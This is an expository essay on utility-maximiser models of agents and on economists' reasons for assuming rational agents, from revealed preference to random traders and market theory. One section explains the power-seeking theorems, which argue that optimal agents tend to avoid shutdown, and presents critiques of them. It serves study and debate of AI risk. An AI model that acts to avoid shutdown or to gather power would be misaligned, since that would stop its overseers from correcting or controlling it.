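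Shah can represent every agent as an expected utility maximiser by starting from the agent's actions and inventing preferences to fit them. Thornley's claim that some agents cannot be represented this way doesn't contradict Shah's result, because Thornley starts from preferences, including preferences between options that nobody ever offers the agent. Expected utility theory therefore rules out certain preferences, such as gaps and cycles, but it rules out behaviour only once we have decided what counts as the same option on different occasions.

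### A shopper who fails the test

That decision is often easy to defend. Someone choosing between raffle tickets presumably cares about the prizes and not the colour of the tickets. If the prizes are the only outcomes and she prefers a bicycle to a guitar, the independence axiom requires her to prefer a 50% chance of the bicycle to a 50% chance of the guitar. The axiom therefore rules out some behaviour, and experimenters have found more elaborate cases in which many people violate it.

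Economists test a similar restriction on shoppers' choices between bundles of goods. The idea of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson, is that if a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she likes the one she bought at least as much. If the other bundle cost less, she must like the one she bought strictly more, since otherwise she would have preferred to buy the cheaper bundle and a little extra.

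Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bread. On Monday an apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $2, and she buys one apple and two loaves for $5. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one loaf, again for $5. Each bundle would have cost only $4 on the day she bought the other. If more of either good is always better, Monday's choice implies that she strictly prefers Monday's bundle and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite, so no fixed utility function fits both.

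Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this kind of contradiction is the only thing that can go wrong. For any finite list of purchases, some increasing utility function makes every purchase a best affordable choice exactly when the revealed preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. This includes longer cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. His theorem also turns the search for a utility function into a search for numbers. There must be a utility Uᵢ for each bundle xᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each set of prices pᵢ, such that for every pair of purchases

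Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ)

The bracket is how much more bundle *j* would have cost than bundle *i* on the day she bought bundle *i*, and λᵢ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to her that day. In the example, both brackets are 4 − 5 = −1. Monday's prices give U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁, and Tuesday's give U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Each bundle would have to be worse than the other, so no such numbers exist.

Afriat also proposed measuring how bad a failure is by cutting every budget by the same percentage and finding the smallest cut that removes the contradiction. Here a 20% cut is enough, because each bundle then costs the full $4 left in the other day's budget, so neither choice reveals a strict preference. The shopper's efficiency score is therefore 0.8, and a perfectly consistent shopper would score 1.

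The failure disappears if her tastes may depend on the day. Suppose her utility from *a* apples and *b* loaves is a × b⁴ on Monday and a⁴ × b on Tuesday. She then spends four fifths of her money on bread on Monday and four fifths on apples on Tuesday, which is what she did. Tastes do sometimes change overnight, but if we allow a new utility function every day, any purchases will fit. The theory therefore predicts nothing without the further, or auxiliary, assumption that tastes are constant. It also needs the assumption that more is better, since a shopper who was indifferent between all bundles would be content with any purchase.

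### Tests that nobody can fail

Even with these assumptions, the test may rule nothing out. Suppose prices stay the same, and the shopper spends all of her $5 on Monday and all of her $10 on Tuesday. She could not have afforded Tuesday's bundle on Monday, so Monday's choice doesn't show which of the two she prefers. Her choices therefore can't contradict each other, whatever she buys. The same is true whenever the budget lines, which show the bundles that use up her money each day, do not cross.

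Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 that economists should check how often someone who chose at random would fail a test. In the example with apples and bread, a bundle picked at random from Monday's budget line would cost less than $5 on Tuesday one time in three, and the same is true of a bundle from Tuesday's line at Monday's prices. The choices contradict each other only if both happen, so a random shopper would fail one time in nine. If the budget lines didn't cross, she would never fail.

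In 2011, Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford turned this into a score, using a measure by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. The score is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, minus the share of all possible choices that would have passed. In the test with apples and bread, a pass scores 1 − 8/9 = 1/9 and a failure scores −8/9. Passing a test that nobody can fail scores 0.

When the score was applied to a large survey of Spanish households, nearly all of them passed the ordinary test, but the score was low because almost any pattern of spending would have passed. This problem is common in household data. Total spending often changes more than relative prices do from one period to the next, so the budget lines seldom cross where choices could reveal inconsistent tastes. A high pass rate is good evidence for consistent tastes only if the households had a fair chance of failing.

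### Short utility functions

Many agents do not face prices, so we need another way to distinguish an informative utility function from one that merely restates the behaviour. Ronny Fernandez proposed one in a reply to Shah. He agrees that every object maximises some utility function, but says we learn about as much from this as from blaming a crime on witchcraft. He suggests that an agent's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by treating the agent as an expected utility maximiser.

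Every policy maximises some utility function, but hardly any maximise one with a short description. The policy of the earlier agent, with two actions and ten steps, is a table of 1,023 bits, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible policies. Fewer than 2⁵¹ utility functions can be written down in 50 bits or less, and each gives only one policy if the environment is known and a fixed rule breaks ties. The claim that the agent maximises one of these functions therefore fits fewer than one policy in 2⁹⁷².

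Shah's recipe usually produces utility functions that take a long description. Anyone who has the utility function can recover the agent's policy from it, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. If the policy is a typical table of 1,023 bits, describing the utility function takes at least about 1,023 bits. By contrast, "maximises the chance of winning at chess" is a short description, even though the policy it determines would be enormous if written out as a table.

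However, a short utility function isn't enough to show that an agent has a goal. For a robot that always twitches left, the utility function "1 for twitching left every time, 0 otherwise" is very short and rules out nearly every other policy, but it adds nothing to the statement that the robot always twitches left. Fernandez compares a program that prints "twitch" over and over with one that models the whole world and works out which action has the highest utility. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so by his test the robot's behaviour is not goal-directed.

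In a more practical version of the idea, the best model is the one most useful to a particular observer. We could predict a chess program's moves by working through its code by hand, but it is usually quicker to ask what we would do in its position if we wanted to win. Shah objected that this version depends too much on the observer's ignorance. Some of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but this is no reason to think the laptops are dangerous. Fernandez replied that his definition also counts mice as goal-directed without implying that they are dangerous, since how dangerous an agent is depends on how good it is at getting what it wants.

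If we measure the length of the shortest program, the result no longer depends on the observer. But no general method can find that program, and for a simple device such as a thermostat, the answer may depend on which machine the program runs on.

### Goals and mistakes

People are harder to describe than chess programs because they make mistakes. To explain what someone does, we need to know both what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call these a reward function R and a planner *p*. The planner, which contains all her skill and biases, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) is what she does.

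Many pairs fit the same policy, and we might hope that the simplest pair is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd pairs are always among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other |

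The pair in the middle row has the same form as Shah's construction. Any pair that fits the person's policy can be used to compute that policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table can be built from the policy with only a few more instructions, so the complexity of all three is within a small constant of the lowest possible.

Reversing both the goal and the way of choosing actions also adds almost no complexity to an explanation. A strong chess player might want to win and choose her moves well. She might equally want to lose and be wrong about how to do so in every position. The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs and predicts exactly the same moves.

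This limits what we can learn from description length. The strong player's policy has a short description because a few pages of program can generate her moves. That program might put "win" in the reward function and the search for good moves in the planner. Or it might put the search in the reward function, giving a reward of 1 to whichever move the search recommends, and use a planner that never looks ahead. The total length is about the same, so Fernandez's test has to decide between them by a few bits, and the choice of machine could reverse the result. A short description is good evidence that the player moves as someone who wanted to win would, but it is not enough to show that she wants to win.

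Watching her for longer would not remove the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her entire policy. The ambiguity does no harm if the observer only wants to predict her moves, but it matters to an assistant who wants to help her, since he might misread her goal and do his best to make her lose. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, without assumptions about the planner, no policy the assistant could adopt is safe. For every policy, there is a possible reward function on which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

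Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so a description of someone's mistakes contains information that is not in her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann do prove the result about simple pairs, but the proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. As with AIXI, someone could invent a language that makes any chosen explanation the shortest.

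Yet people infer each other's aims all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, we assume that chess players usually want to win. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone.

### What most utility functions recommend

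We can also make predictions without knowing an agent's utility function, by asking what most utility functions would lead it to do. Suppose a corridor has a left door that leads to one room and a right door that leads to two. The agent can pick any one of the three rooms and must then stay there forever. If the values of the rooms are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best. Two of the three are on the right, so the probability that going right is best is two-thirds.

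Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved much more general results of this kind that do not require independent draws. They take any assignment of values to states and consider every rearrangement of it. If the values are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to the three rooms. The 10 is on the right in four of them and on the left in two. Whenever going left is best, swapping the value of the left-hand room with that of a room on the right makes going right best. Going right is therefore best in at least half of the rearrangements that are not ties, whatever values we start with. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they call an action optimal for "most" reward functions.

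They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. With V(s) as the most reward an agent could collect starting from state *s*, R(s) as the reward for being in *s* now, and γ as the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay, the power of a state is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front turns a total into an amount per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a room with no way out has a power of 1/2. A room where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other room for good has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random values. (It is a coincidence that this matches the two times in three above.)

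Being switched off or destroyed usually puts an agent in a single state it cannot leave, while surviving gives it access to many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent maximising its average reward over an unlimited future will tend to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, which keeps the game's rules but ignores its normal scoring, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best not to run straight into a ghost.

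The proofs cover agents that choose optimally, know how their environment works, always see its full state, and have finitely many states and actions. The environment must also have a symmetry in which one set of options contains a copy of another. Even then, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, the best route to a larger set of outcomes may temporarily reduce an agent's power. One critic gave the example of a car on a one-way street with four parking places whose values are random. Driving past the first is best three times in four, although staying there would keep more options open.

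The result also depends on what we assign utility to, as we would expect from Ngo's argument. Suppose the agent in the corridor presses one of two buttons after going through a door. The buttons on the right lead to different rooms, while both buttons on the left lead to the same room. If we assign independent random utilities to the final rooms, going right is still best two times in three. But if we assign them to whole histories, including which button the agent pressed, going right is best only half the time, because there are two histories behind each door.

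"Most" here means that every rearrangement of the rewards is counted equally, but nobody chooses rewards that way. Turner and colleagues themselves point out that designers try to specify good rewards. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines whether their theorem and several others support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence, and argues that the leading theorems face five challenges.

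Turner later joined the critics, writing that the paper makes a serious mistake by treating the reward used in training as the thing that a trained agent pursues. Training adjusts an agent's behaviour in response to rewards, but the agent need not end up trying to maximise them, or behaving as the best possible policy would. One discussion of his work drew a comparison with evolution. The best possible human for reproduction would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this tells us nothing about how actual people behave. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to decision procedures that are not optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that make plans and compare them using a utility function of their own, but the theorems assume such an agent and don't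 show whether a particular trained system is one.

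## Why do economists model people as ideal agents?

Like Turner's theorems, economic models of shoppers, workers and firms usually assume agents that choose the best option available, though economists often don't take this literally. For example, Cowen (2001) reports in *How Do Economists Think About Rationality?* that most economists who use expected utility theory to analyse why employees shirk do not believe it describes people accurately. They have several reasons for using it anyway, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

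### The billiard player

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave the best-known reason in 1948. They argued that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of colliding balls, judges every angle exactly and calculates instantly. He does none of this, but his shots must be close to the ones the formulas give, or he would not be an expert.

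Friedman and Savage wanted to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Each costs more on average than it pays out, so buying insurance suggests a dislike of risk and buying a ticket suggests a taste for it. They drew a utility curve for wealth that bends one way over some ranges and the other way over others, which allows one person to make both purchases. They expected the objection that nobody consults such a curve before buying a ticket, and replied that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", in a passage that Starmer (2004) quotes at length in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*. In an as-if model like this, people's choices only have to look as though they followed the rule. Its defenders judge it by its predictions, not by whether it describes how people think.

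Friedman turned this into a general doctrine in a 1953 essay. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book about the essay, describes it as the most cited and controversial piece of writing on method in twentieth-century economics. One of Friedman's examples is the formula for how far an object falls in a vacuum in a given time. The formula works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. So we can't tell whether the air is thin enough to ignore by measuring its pressure. We have to try the formula and see where it works, and Friedman regarded a list of the circumstances in which it works as part of the theory.

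The billiard player is a favourable case because his wins are separate evidence that he plays well. We have no such record for a shopper or someone choosing a pension, so we don't already know that they are experts and can't infer that their choices must be close to the best.

In 1952, Friedman and Savage had little direct evidence about choices under risk and tried to supply some indirectly. They argued that people who think about the axioms of expected utility find them appealing and would not deliberately violate them, which gives some reason to suppose that people do not often violate them in practice. Starmer objects that this argument also needs the premise that people rarely act against principles they accept. A well-tested theory of how people's principles govern their choices could support that premise, but the as-if argument was supposed to make such theories unnecessary.

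### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, who spent much of his career studying how people decide with limited time and computing power, attacked the as-if argument in 1963. He split the theory of the firm into three statements:

- Businesspeople want to maximise profits.
- They can and do make the calculations that identify the most profitable course.
- Prices and quantities are at the levels that maximise firms' profits.

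Friedman argued that the third statement could be well supported even if the first two were false. Simon replied that we can find out whether businesspeople make the calculations by watching them, and they do not. But nobody had observed that actual prices were the profit-maximising ones, or proposed a way to observe this directly, since an observer would need to know what the firm would have earned at every other price. Simon wanted economists to find out how people in firms really decide and to build a theory of markets on that.

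Economists model people as ideal agents partly because they seldom need to know whether a firm is making the largest profit it could. They usually predict the direction of a change, for instance that a tax on sugar will raise the price of sweets and reduce sales, and anyone can check that. Friedman also held that unrealistic assumptions are a weak objection to a theory until someone produces another that predicts better over as wide a range of cases.

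Simon thought that unrealistic assumptions are tolerable when small departures from them cause only small errors in the conclusions. Friedman's own example supports Simon, because physicists have a fuller theory of air resistance that explains why the simple formula fails for feathers. Economists have no comparable theory of how their predictions become less accurate as people get worse at calculating. *The Homo Economicus Under Experimental Attack* (Schlicht, 2020) quotes an 1883 version of this complaint by Gustav Schmoller, who wrote that a chemist who analysed air by considering only the nitrogen, because there is more of it, would be thrown out of the laboratory.

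The philosopher Daniel Hausman later compared Friedman to someone who says that the only relevant test of a used car is to drive it. A road test would be enough if we could drive the car everywhere we will ever want to go, but we can't, so we look under the bonnet. This seems right to methodologists who need predictions about new situations, as economists do whenever a government considers an untried policy.

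### Selection

Friedman also argued that firms go out of business if they stray too far from maximising profits. He acknowledged a similar paper, Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), but Alchian's conclusion was more cautious. Alchian thought that firms could not maximise profits even if they wanted to, because each action has a range of possible results and nobody knows which will occur. In his view, the market instead selects firms after they have acted. A firm survives if it makes some profit, even if it could have made more, and the most successful firms need only do better than their rivals.

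Armen Alchian imagines thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving a day later. If someone moves the stations to another road, the traffic pattern will change, even though no traveller has changed course.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose one firm needs two hours of labour and one hour of machine time to make an item, and another needs one hour of labour and three of machine time. If labour costs $10 an hour and machine time $6, the first firm spends $26 per item and the second spends $28. If wages rise to $15, the costs become $36 and $33. At a price of $34, the first firm loses money and eventually closes, so the industry uses less labour per item, just as it would if every manager had recalculated the best method. Alchian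 points out that this can happen even if every businessman tells an interviewer that he never adjusts his workforce when wages change.

But selection can only favour methods that someone has tried. If a third method would cost $20 and nobody has thought of it, the surviving firms will be using the $33 method, and an economist who assumes perfect optimisation will predict the wrong price and the wrong technology. Trial and error may not lead firms to the better method. Alchian compares a firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether its last experiment was an improvement.

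Long survival is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. We would need to know how many firms started before we could infer anything from one that has lasted a century.

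Alchian thought economists could keep most of their tools, since these show which kinds of firm would do better after a change. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's paper, evolutionary economists now claim it as a founding text, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. Alchian's paper supports that defence only in part. Economists can use it to predict which way an industry will move, but Alchian warned that they may be expecting too much if they think the industry will reach the best possible outcome.

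Selection is also a poor reason to assume that consumers maximise, since a shopper who buys the wrong cereal does not go bankrupt. Schlicht describes an "erosion argument" that might justify the assumption instead. Suppose two people have to divide some money, and custom makes an equal split fair. The proposer will round slightly in her own favour, because a small unfairness hardly bothers her. If she takes 52%, people come to see 52% as normal, and the next proposer takes 54%. After twenty rounds, the proposer would take 90%, much as a selfish person would have done from the start. But Schlicht also reports that proposers in industrial societies still give away an average of 44%. Those societies have had markets for a long time, so either the erosion is very slow or something stops it.

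### Fewer excuses for the modeller

Some economists use ideal agents mainly to limit the explanations they allow themselves. Cowen reports a common view that "errors can be used to explain anything". If a theorist can assume that people hold any mistaken belief, he can explain any boom or slump after the fact.

In 1961, John Muth proposed the hypothesis of rational expectations, which holds that people's forecasts match, on average, the predictions of the economic model they appear in. The forecasts can still be wrong, but not in a way people could have foreseen.

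His idea is easiest to follow with farmers who must decide how much to grow before they know the price. Suppose they grow one tonne for each dollar of the price they expect, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of tonnes grown. If they always expect last year's price, and that was $60, they grow 60 tonnes and the price falls to $40. The next year they grow 40 tonnes, the price returns to $60, and the cycle repeats forever. Any farmer who noticed could make money by growing more when the others grew less. With rational expectations, the expected price must equal the actual price, so P = 100 − P, and farmers grow 50 tonnes and sell them at $50 every year. Assuming rational expectations also saves the modeller from deciding how many past years farmers consider and how much weight they give each one, as he would have to with a rule of thumb.

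It also changes when the circumstances do. If the government announces that it will buy 20 tonnes every year, the price becomes 120 minus the crop, and rational farmers immediately grow 60 tonnes and sell at $60. Farmers who expect last year's price of $50 grow 50 tonnes, sell at $70, and start a new cycle.

Robert Lucas based a famous criticism of economic forecasting on this in 1976. At the time, governments used large statistical models fitted to past behaviour. Lucas pointed out that this behaviour was partly a response to past policy, so a new policy could change the relationships the models relied on. For example, suppose that only unexpected inflation affects output, and that each percentage point of it raises output by 2%. Inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects it to stay there. In the records, a year with 3% inflation has output 2% above normal, so a forecaster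 concludes that 6% inflation would raise output by 8%. If the government then raises inflation to 6%, the gain disappears once people expect that rate, because none of the inflation is unexpected any more.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what they can do, which he hoped a new policy would not change, and to work out their best response to each policy. This is probably the best reason for using ideal agents in economics, because we can't predict from people's habits what they will do when those habits stop benefiting them. The approach depends on tastes staying the same and on people learning about the policy reasonably quickly. Farmers who take five years to notice the government's purchases will behave like neither of the groups above in the meantime.

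Discipline is useful in economic theory, but a disciplined model can still be false. Cowen reports that rational expectations commonly fail in surveys of people's forecasts and in laboratory tests. Some of the theory's predictions about whole economies had done better, but those studies tested several assumptions together. He says most macroeconomists did not accept the assumption as accurate, although most of the important work of the previous thirty years had used it.

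### Convenience, and a standard of welfare

Optimising agents also make the algebra easy. In the shirking example, suppose an employee values an easy week at $50, and losing her job would cost her $2,000. If the chance of being caught is 5%, shirking has an expected cost of $100, so she works. If the chance is 2%, the expected cost is $40, so she shirks. A higher wage discourages shirking because it makes the job more costly to lose. An economist can add this effect to a larger model of unemployment in one line of algebra.

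Real employees do not weigh probabilities so evenly. Cowen mentions that, because of nerves, going from a 99% chance of something good to certainty may be worth far more than going from 1% to 2%, since it ends the worrying. Counting the worry as part of the outcome would rescue the theory but make it unworkable, because every change in probability would create a new outcome with its own utility. Economists who study shirking therefore keep the simple version, judging that nerves make little difference to this problem. They would have to make that judgement again for lotteries or insurance.

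Other economists use ideal agents as a standard rather than a description. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, contrasts economists who care only whether the theory predicts behaviour with those who treat it as a guide to how we ought to choose. For the first group, "rational" means little more than "consistent with the theory". The second group can use the theory to advise people whose choices fall short of it, and Cowen notes that consultants have used it to advise companies on investment and insurance and to help settle lawsuits.

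Economists also use the theory to judge policies. If people choose what is best for them by their own standards, their purchases show how much a tax or a price rise hurts them, and a government can compare that harm with the benefits. An as-if model, in which shoppers merely behave as though they were maximising something, can be enough for forecasting, but judging a policy requires that getting more of that something actually makes people better off.

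### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 Gary Becker showed that the most basic prediction about consumers depends little on their being rational. Suppose a shopper has $100 to spend on two goods, *x* and *y*, which cost $1 each. Her utility is √(xy), so she values them equally and likes to have some of each. Her best choice is 50 of each. If the price of *x* doubles, it becomes 25 of *x* and 50 of *y*.

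Shoppers could instead spend all their money but pick a point on the budget line at random, with every point equally likely. At the old prices, each would buy between 0 and 100 of *x*, and the average would be 50. At the new price, nobody could buy more than 50, so the average would be 25. Someone who saw only the averages could not tell these shoppers from the maximiser.

| Average purchases of *x* | *x* costs $1 | *x* costs $2 |
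|---|---|---|
| Maximiser with utility √(xy) | 50 | 25 |
| Random shoppers | 50 | 25 |
| Maximiser with utility √x + √y | 50 | 16.7 |

The match is with one particular maximiser, as the bottom row shows. A shopper whose utility is √x + √y is more willing to replace one good with the other, so she cuts back further. Becker's random shoppers respond in the same direction as the maximisers in the other two rows, but the size of the response depends on tastes.

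The result holds even if some points on the line are more likely than others. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, lets the shopper spend a random share of her income on *x*, with any distribution. If the average share is α, her income is *I* and the price of *x* is *p*, she buys α*I*/*p* on average, which is what a maximiser with utility x^α y^(1−α) would buy. The average still falls when we compensate her for the higher price. If her income rises to $150, so that she can still afford 50 of each good, she buys an average of 37.5 of *x*. The proof assumes that the distribution of shares stays the same when prices change, so the conclusion could fail if people spent a larger share on whatever had just become more expensive.

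Becker also considered creatures of habit, who try to keep buying what they bought before (Peck, 2004). Even they have to change what they buy, because 50 of each good now costs $150 and they have only $100. All these shoppers have limited budgets.

Becker saw his result as support for standard economics, because the theory of markets could hold even if critics were right about individuals. The statistician Cosma Shalizi draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). He argues that if the assumption that people maximise is superfluous, that is a strange reason to keep it, since any other irrelevant assumption could be added just as well. He attributes the results to institutions, which stop consumers from spending more than they have and firms from making losses indefinitely. A higher price makes more production methods profitable, so more firms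 can stay in the market whatever their managers are trying to do.

Shalizi adds that Becker's argument undermines the use of demand to measure welfare, and the example supports him. The maximiser would need about $141 at the new prices to be as well off as before, so the price rise has cost her about $41. An economist who saw only average purchases would calculate the same loss for the random shoppers, but for them the figure would be meaningless because they were not trying to get anything.

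Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, review six experiments that used random choice as the rival hypothesis to maximisation. They judge the as-if defence "weak" in several senses and think it has badly influenced the design of such experiments. Bronars's warning about tests that random shoppers would pass also applies to downward-sloping demand curves, which are not evidence that shoppers maximise.

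### Random traders

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder extended the idea from shoppers to a whole market. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when the two meet. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. Gode and Sunder ran five such markets with different values and costs, and compared three kinds of trader: business students, programs that generated random prices between 1 and 200, and programs that generated random prices but could not trade at a loss. They called the programs "zero-intelligence" traders because the programs did not remember, learn or try to make a profit.

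They measured efficiency, which is the traders' total profit as a percentage of the most they could have made together. The students averaged nearly 98% and the unrestricted programs 78%. The programs that could not trade at a loss averaged almost 99%.

To see why, suppose three buyers value an item at $10, $6 and $1, and three sellers can supply it at a cost of $2, $7 and $12. The greatest possible gain is $8, when only the first buyer and first seller trade. If no one may trade at a loss and trading continues until no more trades are possible, there is only one other possible result. The $10 buyer trades with the $7 seller and the $6 buyer with the $2 seller, for a total gain of $7. Efficiency is therefore at least 87.5%, however foolish the traders are. If losses are allowed and everyone trades, the items cost $21 to supply but are worth only $17 to the buyers, for a total loss of $4.

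Gode and Sunder concluded that a market can partly substitute for individual rationality. But high efficiency is easier to achieve than equilibrium prices, because the most valuable trades count the most towards efficiency and are also the easiest to make by chance. In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the average price among random traders comes close to the theoretical equilibrium only when supply and demand have suitable shapes, such as the roughly symmetrical ones in the original markets. With other shapes, prices converged on the equilibrium only after Cliff and Bruten gave the trading programs a simple ability to learn.

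Paul Brewer and colleagues found another difference in 2002, using markets in which the experimenters continually replaced traded units. Prices still moved to equilibrium among human traders, but not among the random programs. Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat objected to Gode and Sunder's presentation of the ban on losses as a market rule, because an auctioneer who doesn't know a buyer's private value can't enforce it. The buyer has to refuse loss-making deals herself, which is a modest form of rationality.

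Financial markets may also need only a modest amount of rationality. Cowen points out that share prices can remain hard to predict even when many investors are grossly irrational, as long as the other investors can't foresee their mistakes. Investors who could foresee those mistakes would profit by trading against the people making them.

### Rational people and almost any total

Rational shoppers are neither necessary nor sufficient for demand to slope downwards. Suppose Dan owns 10 loaves of bread and always eats one apple with each loaf, while Eve owns 10 apples and spends a tenth of her income on bread. An apple costs $1. When a loaf also costs $1, Dan's bread is worth $10, so he can have 5 loaves and 5 apples. Eve buys 1 loaf, which brings total demand to 6 loaves. When a loaf costs $4, Dan's bread is worth $40, so he can have 8 loaves and 8 apples. Eve buys a quarter of a loaf, and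 total demand is 8.25 loaves. Both are rational, but total demand for bread rises with its price because the higher price makes Dan richer, and he spends more of his income on bread than Eve does.

Hugo Sonnenschein asked in the early 1970s how strange such totals can be. Together with work by Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu, published in 1974, his answer became the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. It concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. If everyone is rational, total excess demand has three properties:

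- It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes it jump.
- It does not change if every price is multiplied by the same number.
- Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. Economists call this Walras's law.

By the theorem, rationality implies essentially nothing about total excess demand beyond these three properties. In Debreu's version, for any function with these properties and any positive number ε, however small, there is an economy with as many consumers as goods whose total excess demand equals that function wherever each price is at least a fraction ε of the sum of all prices. Every consumer in it has continuous preferences, always wants more, and prefers mixtures to extremes. The function can rise and fall any number of times, so the economy can have many equilibria, some of which may be unstable.

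The proof depends on being free to choose both the consumers' tastes and what they own, and it does not imply that real economies behave wildly. Peck compares Becker's result with Werner Hildenbrand's 1983 finding that, in a large and varied population, a suitable spread of incomes is enough to make total demand slope downwards. The theory of markets is still testable despite the theorem. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that if an economist also knows how individual incomes varied along with prices, inequalities like Afriat's can contradict the assumption that everyone is rational.

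Becker's and Debreu's results are consistent with each other. Becker got a well-behaved market without rationality by fixing everyone's income at $100 and keeping the spread of spending shares the same. Debreu assumed rationality but left incomes and tastes open, and almost any market was possible. Much of the order in a market model evidently comes from assumptions about budgets and how people differ from one another.

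### Arrow's auxiliary assumptions

Kenneth Arrow, one of the founders of the modern theory of markets, argued similarly in 1986 that the hypothesis of rationality is weak by itself, and that economists get strong conclusions from it only by adding other assumptions. The most important is often that people are alike. A macroeconomist who gives everybody the same tastes and resources can treat the whole population as one large consumer, which removes the difficulties that Sonnenschein found. But people trade because they differ, so a model that assumes they are alike leaves out the main thing that happens in a market. Dan and Eve would have had no reason to exchange bread for apples if they had owned and liked the same things.

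Arrow also thought that rationality could demand more calculation than anyone can do. Economists had long praised prices for reducing how much people need to know. A baker, for example, needs to know what flour costs, but not why. But Arrow (1986) pointed out in *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System* that the full theory requires a price for every good at every future date in every possible circumstance. If there are 100 goods and each year's harvest is either good or bad, there are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible sequences of harvests lasting one to ten years, so the theory requires 204,600 prices.

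Most of these markets do not exist. The baker can't buy flour today to be delivered in year seven only if that year's harvest is bad, so he has to predict what flour will cost. To do that, he needs a model of the economy that includes the forecasts of everyone else trying to predict the same prices. Arrow considered this a far greater burden than choosing the best purchases at known prices. Similar problems arise when a few large firms dominate a market, since each has to work out how customers and rivals will respond to its price.

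Muth's farmers avoid this difficulty only because their whole economy is a single equation. In a realistic model, assuming rational expectations leaves the modeller fewer choices, but it also means that everyone in the model must solve a problem that the modeller may be unable to solve. The as-if argument partly answers this objection, but the billiard player had years of practice on the same table, while a household gets only one attempt at deciding how much to save for retirement.

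### Analogies and imaginary worlds

Many economists accept most of these criticisms but still build models with ideal agents. In 2014, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler suggested that this is because economists often use a model as an analogy rather than as a general rule. A doctor with a puzzling patient may think of earlier patients with similar symptoms without claiming that any of them approximates this one. Similarly, an economist can compare a real market with several imaginary ones and judge which it resembles most.

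Robert Sugden had made a related proposal in 2000. He argued that a good model describes a credible imaginary world, much as a realistic novel does, and that we infer that what happens there might well happen in the real world. One of his examples was George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for used cars. Suppose owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $10,000, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will offer to sell. Those cars are worth an average of $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so a buyer who works this out refuses to pay $6,000. The same reasoning rules out every other price, and no cars are sold, although every sale would have benefited both sides.

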